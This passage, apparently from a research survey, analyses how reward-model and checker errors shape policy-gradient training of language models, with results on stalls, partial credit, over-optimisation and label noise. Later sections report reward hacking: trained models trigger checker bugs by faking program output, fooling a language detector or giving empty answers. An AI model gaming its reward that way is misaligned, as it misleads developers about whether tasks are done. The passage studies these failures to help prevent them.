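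*Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) calls this attraction a gravity well. The attraction also weakens the known guarantees for policy gradients. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that after t updates the average reward is within 5/(t·c²) of the maximum, where c is the lowest probability the best output has had so far. In the example, c falls from 1 to 0.37 per cent, which makes this bound about seven times larger.

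### Harmless, helpful and harmful errors

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. They consider a single prompt, a finite set of outputs and a softmax policy whose logits are weighted sums of each output's features, and they assume exact average updates and very small steps.

| Reward error | Usual effect |
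|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's starting average | Benign |
| A wrong score for a very unlikely output | Benign |
| A low score for a likely, mediocre output | Beneficial |
| A middling score for a likely, bad output | Harmful, because the policy stalls there |
| A score above the best output's for a bad output | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |

The first kind of error is benign because an output that scores below average generally loses probability. If the reward model gives the bad output in the example 0.1 instead of 0, the average proxy reward is 0.23 and the policy still moves away from that output. The exception is an error that puts the best output below the average.

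The second kind is benign because a softmax update scales each output's effect by its probability. This holds even with exact updates, so it does not depend on whether training samples the output. But the proof covers only short training runs. For features of length 1 and an error of 1, the misjudged outputs must start with a total probability below about one in a million for the proof to guarantee that the policy stays within 1 per cent of the one trained on correct rewards for a single unit of time. The permitted probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the result does not rule out a rare output with a very high proxy reward taking over later.

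### How long the stall can last

The central theorem compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that scores the mediocre output as low as the bad ones. Let p₀ be the best output's starting probability. As p₀ approaches zero, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to p₀^(−14/13) to reach a nearly maximal true reward, while training on the proxy takes time at most proportional to 1/p₀. The difference can therefore be arbitrarily large.

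The proof first shows that the best output keeps losing probability until almost all the probability is on the mediocre one. The other outputs then have a total probability of at most order p₀^(14/13). The average update is now so small that escaping takes time at least proportional to the inverse of that total.

The two exponents are close, so the proven gap grows slowly. Making p₀ a thousand times smaller multiplies the ratio of the two bounds by only 1.7. The actual gap can grow much faster. If the best output in the three-output example starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, training takes about 69,000 units with the correct reward and about 660 with the flawed one, so the ratio rises from about 8 to about 100.

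The theorem also requires that the policy already gives the mediocre output a probability of nearly 90 per cent or more. Neither the three-output example nor Shang and colleagues' own experiments meet this condition, yet the same stall occurs in both. Their experiments used five outputs, one with a reward of 1, one with 0.8 and three with −1. The mediocre output started with a probability of 50 per cent and the best with 5, 10 or 15 per cent. With correct rewards, the policy first moved to the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output started with a lower probability. When they instead gave the mediocre output a reward of −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. Training on sampled outputs instead of exact averages gave similar results.

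GRPO should stall for less time, because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all outputs are mediocre. With very large groups, the time in the three-output example would fall from 640 units to about 45 without the error, and from 77 to about 16 with it. The error would still help, but by a factor of about three instead of about eight. Small groups would gain less from dividing by the standard deviation, because most of them would not contain the best output.

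### When the mediocre output leads to the best one

So far each output has had its own parameter, but in a language model one update affects many outputs. Shang and colleagues represent this by the similarity of feature vectors. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, raising the probability of one lowers that of the other, and the stall lasts longer. For some starting policies the stall never ends, even though parameters exist that would make the best output almost certain, so the policy is as stuck as RLS at a local optimum.

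If the two outputs have similar features, reinforcing the mediocre one also makes the best one more likely, so scoring the mediocre one low can be harmful. Shang and colleagues prove that if the similarity is high enough, the policy never gives the best output a higher probability than the mediocre one.

Giving a reward of 0 to a proof with one missing step could also discourage the steps that a complete proof needs, because the two proofs may share most of their text. Underrating a guess based on a common but unreliable shortcut is safer, because the guess shares much less with a complete proof. The incomplete proof and the guess could have the same true reward, so a developer cannot tell from the true reward alone whether underrating an answer would help.

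### Counting only the errors that matter

Developers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of preference examples in which the model scores the preferred output higher. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected output scores below the policy's average for that prompt. Training will discourage such an output anyway. For example, if the preferred output scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.3 and the average is 0.6, only ordinary accuracy counts an error.

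Training will also discourage the preferred output in this case. That may help if the output is mediocre, but not if it is the best one available. Preference labels record only which of two outputs is better, so the measure cannot distinguish these cases.

To test the measure, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using the policy-gradient method RLOO, and ran each combination three times. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward, calculated from their published results.

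| Language model | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts better for the two Llama models but makes little or no difference for the other two. With only 13 reward models, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation beyond ±0.3 about one time in three. For Qwen, the measure treats almost no errors as harmless. Qwen had not yet learned to follow instructions, so its average reward was probably low and few rejected outputs scored below it.

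A developer mainly wants to know which reward model to choose. Ordinary accuracy ranks the same reward model first for all four language models, and that reward model is never the best. Harm-aware accuracy ranks the best one first for both Llama models. For OLMo, the reward model it ranks first raised the true reward by 0.218, less than the 0.236 from the one ordinary accuracy ranks first and the 0.281 from the best.

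Neither measure predicts the worst failure. The reward model InternLM2-1.8B ranked 83 per cent of pairs correctly, the sixth-highest accuracy of the 13 reward models, but training Llama-3.2-1B with it lowered the true reward by 1.9. A GPT judge preferred the trained model to the original in 0.9 per cent of comparisons. Every other reward model raised Llama's true reward, by 0.35 to 0.46. For OLMo, however, InternLM2-1.8B produced the largest gain.

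### Partial credit

The three-output example also applies to partial credit, a common choice in reward design. Suppose a response must satisfy two constraints and earns a reward of 0.5 for each. A response that satisfies only the easier one is a mediocre output. If only complete success has any value, that response's true reward is 0, and the partial credit is a harmful error because it can make the policy stall.

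Shang and colleagues tested this with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, using pairs of constraints from the instruction-following benchmark IFBench. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. They compared partial credit with a binary reward of 1 for satisfying both constraints and 0 otherwise. If the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could lead it to learn both. If the model was about equally good at both, either reward usually worked. They found the same pattern in a Llama and an OLMo model.

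The binary reward was unreliable when complete successes were rare. The policy learned both constraints in roughly half of the runs and neither in the rest. If one output in 1,000 satisfies both constraints, even a group of 96 outputs, the size used for Qwen, contains a success only about 9 per cent of the time. The other groups give no training signal.

The general pattern did not hold for some pairs with very unequal starting rates, where the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed with the binary reward. This fits the result on similar outputs if practising one constraint also helps with the other, though the experiments did not test that explanation. Shang and colleagues cite work that starts with partial credit and switches to the binary reward later. This did better than using the binary reward throughout when there were almost no complete successes at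 the start.

### Accurate rewards that barely separate likely outputs

A reward model can also slow learning even if it ranks every output correctly. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, but a policy gradient depends on it. Scores of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 rank the example's three outputs correctly, but all advantages are 50 times smaller than with the true rewards. A plain policy gradient with the same step size would take 50 times as long.

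In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this separation by the variance of the rewards over outputs sampled from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the starting variance averaged over training prompts. Low variance makes the training objective flat. The gradient and its rate of change are both small, so the policy cannot quickly reach a steeper region.

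Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, but fast with one that ranks almost all pairs wrongly, if that model gives a good output a much higher score than all others. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because a large gap between the scores of two outputs has little effect if the policy almost never produces one of them.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63 that ranked 59 to 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward while keeping its order. This model had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models. In the first two epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect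 reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training on imperfect rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine high accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

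In the three-output example, training with the correct reward stalls at a mediocre output even though its starting variance is higher than the flawed reward's (0.059 versus 0.010). The variance later falls to about 0.002 because the policy produces almost nothing but the mediocre output. Training is faster with the flawed reward, so a developer who checked the variance only before training would choose the slower reward.

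### Why random noise does not have this effect

The helpful errors in these results are systematic, because they lower the average score of a particular output. Random errors with mean zero leave the average update unchanged, so the mediocre output's logit still grows at 0.102 on average. If Youden's index J is positive, random flips of a pass-or-fail verdict shrink all average advantages by the same factor, so the mediocre output's logit still grows 12 times as fast as the best one's.

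On Hurdle, by contrast, a single evaluation error at the peak can let RLS escape, because RLS acts on one comparison. A fixed error in a reward model could lower the mediocre output's average score, but an error with a random sign is just as likely to raise it.

To introduce a helpful error on purpose, a developer would need to know which outputs the policy often produces and which of them are mediocre. The developer could find out by having people assess sampled outputs, although the answer differs between prompts and changes during training. The developer would also need to know whether the policy ever produces anything better. If the policy never sampled the best output in the example, correct rewards would still raise the average true reward from 0.15 to 0.5. Scoring the mediocre output 0 would leave the average at 0.15, because the proxy would no longer distinguish mediocre from bad.

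The effect of such an error also depends on whether training lasts long enough to make up for the slow start and whether the mediocre outputs share features with better ones. The second condition is especially hard to judge for a large language model, and if we misjudge it, an error we expected to help could do harm.

Changing the update rule avoids some of these questions. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies three outputs with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1, 5 and 94 per cent. The ordinary policy gradient moves towards the second output and needs more than 7,000 updates to escape it. The third output keeps the average reward down, so the second output has a positive advantage and the update reinforces it.

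Their method leaves the rewards unchanged but gives little weight to rare outputs with below-average rewards. Its limiting form ignores all below-average outputs. When the policy is near a suboptimal output, the limiting form's escape time has an upper bound that grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of that output's probability to the best output's. The bound is also inversely proportional to the total probability of all other outputs, so escape can still be slow if the policy almost always produces the suboptimal one.

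The method does not always prevent the initial detour. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the mediocre output's logit initially grows about nine times as fast as the best output's under the limiting form. Mei and Osband also construct a case with shared parameters in which their method can settle permanently on a suboptimal policy. But in experiments with a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, the method recovered from bad starting policies faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

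## When the reward is only a proxy: why a higher score can mean a worse result

In runtime analysis, a search succeeds when it reaches the best solution of the uncorrupted function. Errors help on Hurdle because the slope beyond each local optimum leads to solutions that are better on that function. When a policy is trained on a proxy reward, errors can at best free it from a local optimum of the proxy, and its true reward may then rise or fall.

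### A landscape with two peaks

In this example, five solutions lie in a row, each a neighbour of the next. The proxy has a local optimum at position 2 and its highest peak at position 5. The table gives two possible sets of true rewards.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| True reward if the proxy is accurate | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| True reward if the proxy overrates positions 4 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

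A hill climber that starts at position 2 and compares proxy rewards correctly stays there forever, with a true reward of 3 in both cases. If it proposes a step left or right at random and misjudges 5 per cent of comparisons, it takes about 86 steps on average to reach position 4, and in the long run it spends 90 per cent of its time at position 5. Its average proxy reward rises from 3 to 4.84.

The average true reward also rises to 4.84 if the proxy is accurate, but falls to 0.20 if the proxy overrates positions 4 and 5. The search behaves identically in both cases because it never receives the true reward.

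### How much of a high score is luck

High scores tend to contain favourable errors even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose the true quality of each candidate and the error in its score are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The best of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest of 16 averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a given score. The winner's true quality therefore averages only 1.25, compared with 1.77 when choosing by true quality.

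Averaging four scores per candidate raises the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.58 if the error is drawn anew for each score, but repeated scoring makes no difference if each candidate's error is fixed.

With 1,000 candidates, the winner's score averages 4.58 and its true quality 2.29. The gap between them is larger than with 16 candidates, but the winner's true quality is also higher. Under these assumptions, stronger selection always brings some real improvement.

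A pass-or-fail checker instead puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts, and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. If a developer keeps sampling until an answer passes, that answer has a 69 per cent chance of being correct, and allowing more attempts does not raise that figure. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of faulty tests for program code, cites earlier work that found such a ceiling in practice.

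### When a few errors are very large

A higher score can mean lower quality if very large errors are common enough. If quality is still normally distributed but errors follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, where an error is at least x with probability 1/x², candidates with a score of 4 have an average true quality of about 1.0. That average falls to about 0.3 at a score of 10 and about 0.03 at a score of 100. Quality almost never exceeds 4, so a score of 100 must be nearly all error.

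More candidates then make the winner worse. The largest error is typically about 5 among 16 candidates and about 120 among 10,000. The search ends up selecting the candidate with the largest error, which is about as good as a random one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the RLHF penalty for drifting from the reference model can also fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Under the Pareto distribution, one output in 100 million has an error of at least 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 100. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model is only about 0.13, and its true reward hardly changes. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, a weak enough penalty does let the true reward rise. The open reward models that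 Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails.

Real errors need not be independent of quality, however, and training may favour outputs on which a reward model is especially unreliable.

### Over-optimisation in language models

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as a systematic shift towards outputs that maximise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Typical results are needlessly long answers, flattery and showy formatting. The paper connects reward hacking with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall.

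In their classic study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising against a proxy affects the true reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model to define the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels and optimised policies against those proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the initial model.

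For choosing the best of n outputs, "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the change in gold reward with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial model and α and β are fitted constants. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxy models and more labels reduced this overoptimisation.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, found the same pattern with newer models. Their gold model had 8 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 774 million and 2.7 billion. The proxy reward rose under every algorithm, but the gold reward eventually fell under most of the standard ones.

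They traced much of the failure to unfamiliar outputs. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 per cent of comparisons between supported responses, but on only 58 to 62 per cent of comparisons between unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed.

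In a more realistic test, GPT-4o replaced the gold model as judge. After 79 steps of PPO, the trained policy was about as good as the original, which won 49 per cent of comparisons. After 158 steps, the original won 53 per cent. The decline is small, but a developer watching only the proxy reward would have missed it, because that reward kept rising.

A wrong score does the most direct damage when it reverses the sign of an output's advantage, so that training makes a bad output more likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to move to reverse each sign. Their method downweights outputs whose sign a small change would reverse. In most of their tests, it beat the alternatives, including Dai and colleagues' method.

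### Mislabelled preferences after reinforcement learning

In theory, random mistakes in preference labels need not create false peaks. With unlimited labels spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model would still rank the outputs in the right order, but the differences in reward would be smaller. If 30 per cent of labels are flipped at random, an output that annotators prefer 73 per cent of the time wins only 59 per cent of recorded comparisons, and under the Bradley–Terry model its reward lead shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. Even an output that every annotator prefers can lead by no more than 0.85.

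Real datasets are limited, and flipped labels make them less informative. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, the margin by which the better output wins shrinks to 40 per cent of its original size, and measuring it as well as before takes about six times as many labels. With fewer labels, some of the mistakes remain in the reward model as fixed errors.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested how such mistakes affect the trained policy. They trained one 3-billion-parameter reward model on the original labels and another after randomly flipping 30 per cent of them. They then ran PPO with each, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The policy trained with the original labels improved throughout and had a win rate of 74.3 per cent on helpfulness questions. With the flipped labels, the gold reward fell late in training and the win rate was 48.7 per cent.

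Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of the original preferences in this dataset, HH-RLHF, are unreliable. If a quarter were already wrong, flipping 30 per cent of all the labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 40 per cent. The experiment therefore compares moderate noise with heavy noise.

Flipping labels damaged reward models far more on some datasets than on others. When a model was trained on the carefully selected Skywork data, its accuracy on a separate benchmark fell from 83.9 per cent to 69.4 per cent with 20 per cent of labels flipped, and to 60.6 per cent with 40 per cent flipped. With HH-RLHF, the same levels of flipping reduced accuracy only from 66.5 per cent to 65.8 and 64.4 per cent. Removing doubtful labels helped even without added noise. A reward model trained on the half of the HH-RLHF pairs that were easiest to fit produced a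 better policy than one trained on all of them.

Lower noise rates also did harm. Dai and colleagues added 15 per cent label noise to the training data of a proxy with 1.1 billion parameters. Every algorithm they tested reached a lower gold reward than it did without the added noise.

Annotators are more likely to disagree about some answers than others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate a separate error rate for each example, using a small set of trusted labels. Each example is a single answer labelled good or bad. Let μ be the probability that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν the probability that a bad answer gets a good one. When the recorded label is good, they replace the usual training loss with

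((1 − ν)·ℓ₁ − μ·ℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν),

where ℓ₁ is the loss if the label is good and ℓ₀ the loss if it is bad. A matching formula covers bad labels. The denominator is Youden's index J for that example. If the two rates are right, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels on average.

In their tests, Pan and colleagues kept 5 per cent of the labels clean and corrupted the rest at rates that varied between examples. On one dataset, HelpSteer, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels predicted worse than guessing the average (R² of −0.19, where 1 is perfect). Correcting for label errors with a single error rate for all examples raised R² to 0.10, and estimating separate rates raised it to 0.34.

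The correction also improved the safety scores of trained policies. The study corrupted safety labels in the same way and trained two policies with GRPO. On HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, the correction raised the safety score from 0.67 to 0.79 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.52 to 0.70 for Llama-3.1-8B. The study did not train policies on the original labels, so it is unclear how much of the damage the correction repaired.

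### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to exploit some errors in its reward. Egashira and colleagues deliberately created such errors in a task that involved adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, so they could always calculate the right answer. They altered the checker in different ways and trained two models with DAPO. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new problems.

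| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with a certain opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
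| Accepts any output with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The random errors slowed learning but did limited damage. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English, and therefore nearly all correct answers at first, only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified.

Accepting near misses made learning stop early. By about step 50, the checker accepted almost every wrong answer because the models had learned to get close to the right one. Nearly all outputs in a group then received the same reward, which left little difference between them to learn from.

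The two word-based errors had very different effects because each word came with a different way of answering. With the opening word, the models mostly still did the arithmetic as before, but with the programming word they imitated a program and made up its result. Each reward for the programming word therefore strengthened a way of answering that was usually wrong.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage, calculated from true rewards, of the outputs that contain a given pattern. To test it, they trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase. The result depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training:

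- If the phrase was common and came with worse answers, accuracy collapsed.
- If the phrase came with better answers, accuracy usually levelled off early, even if the phrase was rare at first.
- If the phrase was rare and came with worse answers, the model used it less and less, and training was hardly affected.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to how well training will go. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing errors in only one direction, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start but training went worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model to overestimate, or all to underestimate. Youden's index has the same weakness when measured only before training, because the policy can raise the false-positive rate during training.

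Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's structure matters more than its rate. In one study, faulty unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on separate tests. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps. In another study, a language model judged mathematical answers, and 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

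The survey takes its distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues, so it does not independently support that distinction. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. But exploitable checkers are common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two collections of programming tasks, where 25 to 28.5 per cent of the tasks had tests that accepted a wrong solution.

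### An exploitable error that worked only half the time

One experiment suggests that randomness can protect a policy from a checker's errors. Egashira and colleagues repeated the tests with errors that occurred only some of the time when an output met the condition. When the condition was the programming word, an error that always occurred caused a collapse. An error that occurred 80 per cent of the time severely delayed training, and Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50 per cent, the models did not learn to exploit the error, and training went almost as well as with a correct checker.

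Comparing average rewards suggests an explanation. A wrong answer that triggers the error gets an average reward of 1 if the error always occurs, 0.8 if it occurs 80 per cent of the time and 0.5 if it occurs half the time. The average reward for doing the arithmetic equals the model's accuracy, which rises from about 0.2 to about 0.9 during training with a correct checker. If the error always occurs, exploiting it is always at least as good as doing the arithmetic. If it occurs 80 per cent of the time, the exploit is better at first but worse than well-learned arithmetic, which fits Qwen's recovery. If it occurs half the time, the exploit is worse once accuracy passes 50 per cent, and the models apparently reached that accuracy before the exploit could spread.

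The errors that had made learning level off became gradually less harmful as they occurred less often. The same arithmetic explains why. A correct answer with the opening word always earns 1, while a wrong one earns q on average, where q is the probability of the error. Being correct therefore earns an extra 1 − q, which is zero at q = 1 and half the normal incentive at q = 0.5.

The checker in this result became more accurate on the outputs that triggered the error, because it wrongly accepted half of them instead of all. The result therefore does not show that adding noise to a faulty reward would help. If the error always occurred and random noise flipped 25 per cent of all rewards, the exploit and a correct answer would still earn the same average reward, 0.75.

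Occasionally using a better checker has a similar effect to making the error less frequent. When Egashira and colleagues used the correct checker at every tenth step, they largely prevented the early levelling-off but only slowed the collapse. Using it at every second step prevented the collapse. The exploit's average reward is about 0.9 when the correct checker is used at every tenth step, roughly the same as a well-trained policy's, but only 0.5 when it is used at every second step.

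A developer could also choose at random between two checkers with different weaknesses, so that an exploit of one works half the time. Averaging both verdicts would lower the exploit's average reward by the same amount without adding randomness, but it requires a second evaluation. Neither method helps if the checkers share the weakness.

### Noise as a brake on over-optimisation

Noise can slow learning, so it might keep a policy from over-optimising a flawed proxy. After the same number of steps, a policy trained with noisy rewards may have moved less far from the initial model and had less opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

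Errors with mean zero do not slow a plain policy gradient on average, but random flips of a pass-or-fail reward do, because they multiply the average update by J. At J = 0.8, 100 noisy steps move the policy about as far as 80 clean ones, in the same average direction. Stopping after 80 clean steps would give much the same policy with less computation and less random variation.

Random flips also weaken the reward relative to the drift penalty, which has the same effect as raising τ to τ/J. At J = 0.8, raising the penalty by 25 per cent would therefore produce the same final policy without the extra randomness.

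In GRPO, mean-zero reward errors can slow learning because they increase the standard deviation by which the algorithm divides. In a large group, independent errors with the same variance as the correct rewards would shrink the average signal to about 71 per cent of its error-free size. A smaller step size would have nearly the same effect.

Choosing the best of 16 candidates gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the winner's true quality and its fixed error both average 1.25. Adding a fresh error with standard deviation 1 lowers both to about 1.02. Picking the best of only 8 without the fresh error lowers both to about 1.01. The noise reduces selection for the fixed error, but it reduces selection for quality just as much.

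Noise would do better than these alternatives only if it hid exploitable errors more than it hid real improvements. That could happen in a search that acts on single comparisons, if the fixed errors were small and the improvements large. But large fixed errors do the most damage, and fresh errors with a standard deviation of 1 barely hide a fixed error of 10. Noise of that size does hide small improvements, which are often all that remain late in a search.

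In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, flipping preference labels made the policy move further from the reference model than it did with the original labels, while its gold reward fell. This counts against the idea that label noise limits how far the policy moves. It is not direct evidence against noise drawn anew at each evaluation, because the label mistakes had become fixed errors in the reward model before PPO began.

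Stopping early and strengthening the penalty have limits too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty had much the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, and did not raise the gold reward reached at a given distance from the initial model. Dai and colleagues found that penalties prevented over-optimisation only while the policy stayed close to where it started. They also tested holding the proxy reward near a chosen limit, but the gold reward kept changing. A developer therefore needs some measure of the true reward to decide when to stop, and would need the same measure to decide how much noise to add.

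A fair test would train several copies of one model on the same prompts with the same flawed reward model. Some would train with fresh noise, while others would use early stopping, a stronger penalty or a smaller step size. Each method would get the same number of scored outputs and the same number of true-reward measurements for choosing its settings. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds and assess the finished policies on separate prompts.

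If the clean run's true reward had already peaked, comparing it with the noisy runs only after a fixed number of steps would favour any method that slows training. The researchers should plot true reward against distance from the initial model. If the noisy runs merely move more slowly along the same curve, noise has no advantage over stopping early. Noise would have an advantage only if those runs reached a higher true reward at the same distance, or a higher peak for the same amount of computation.
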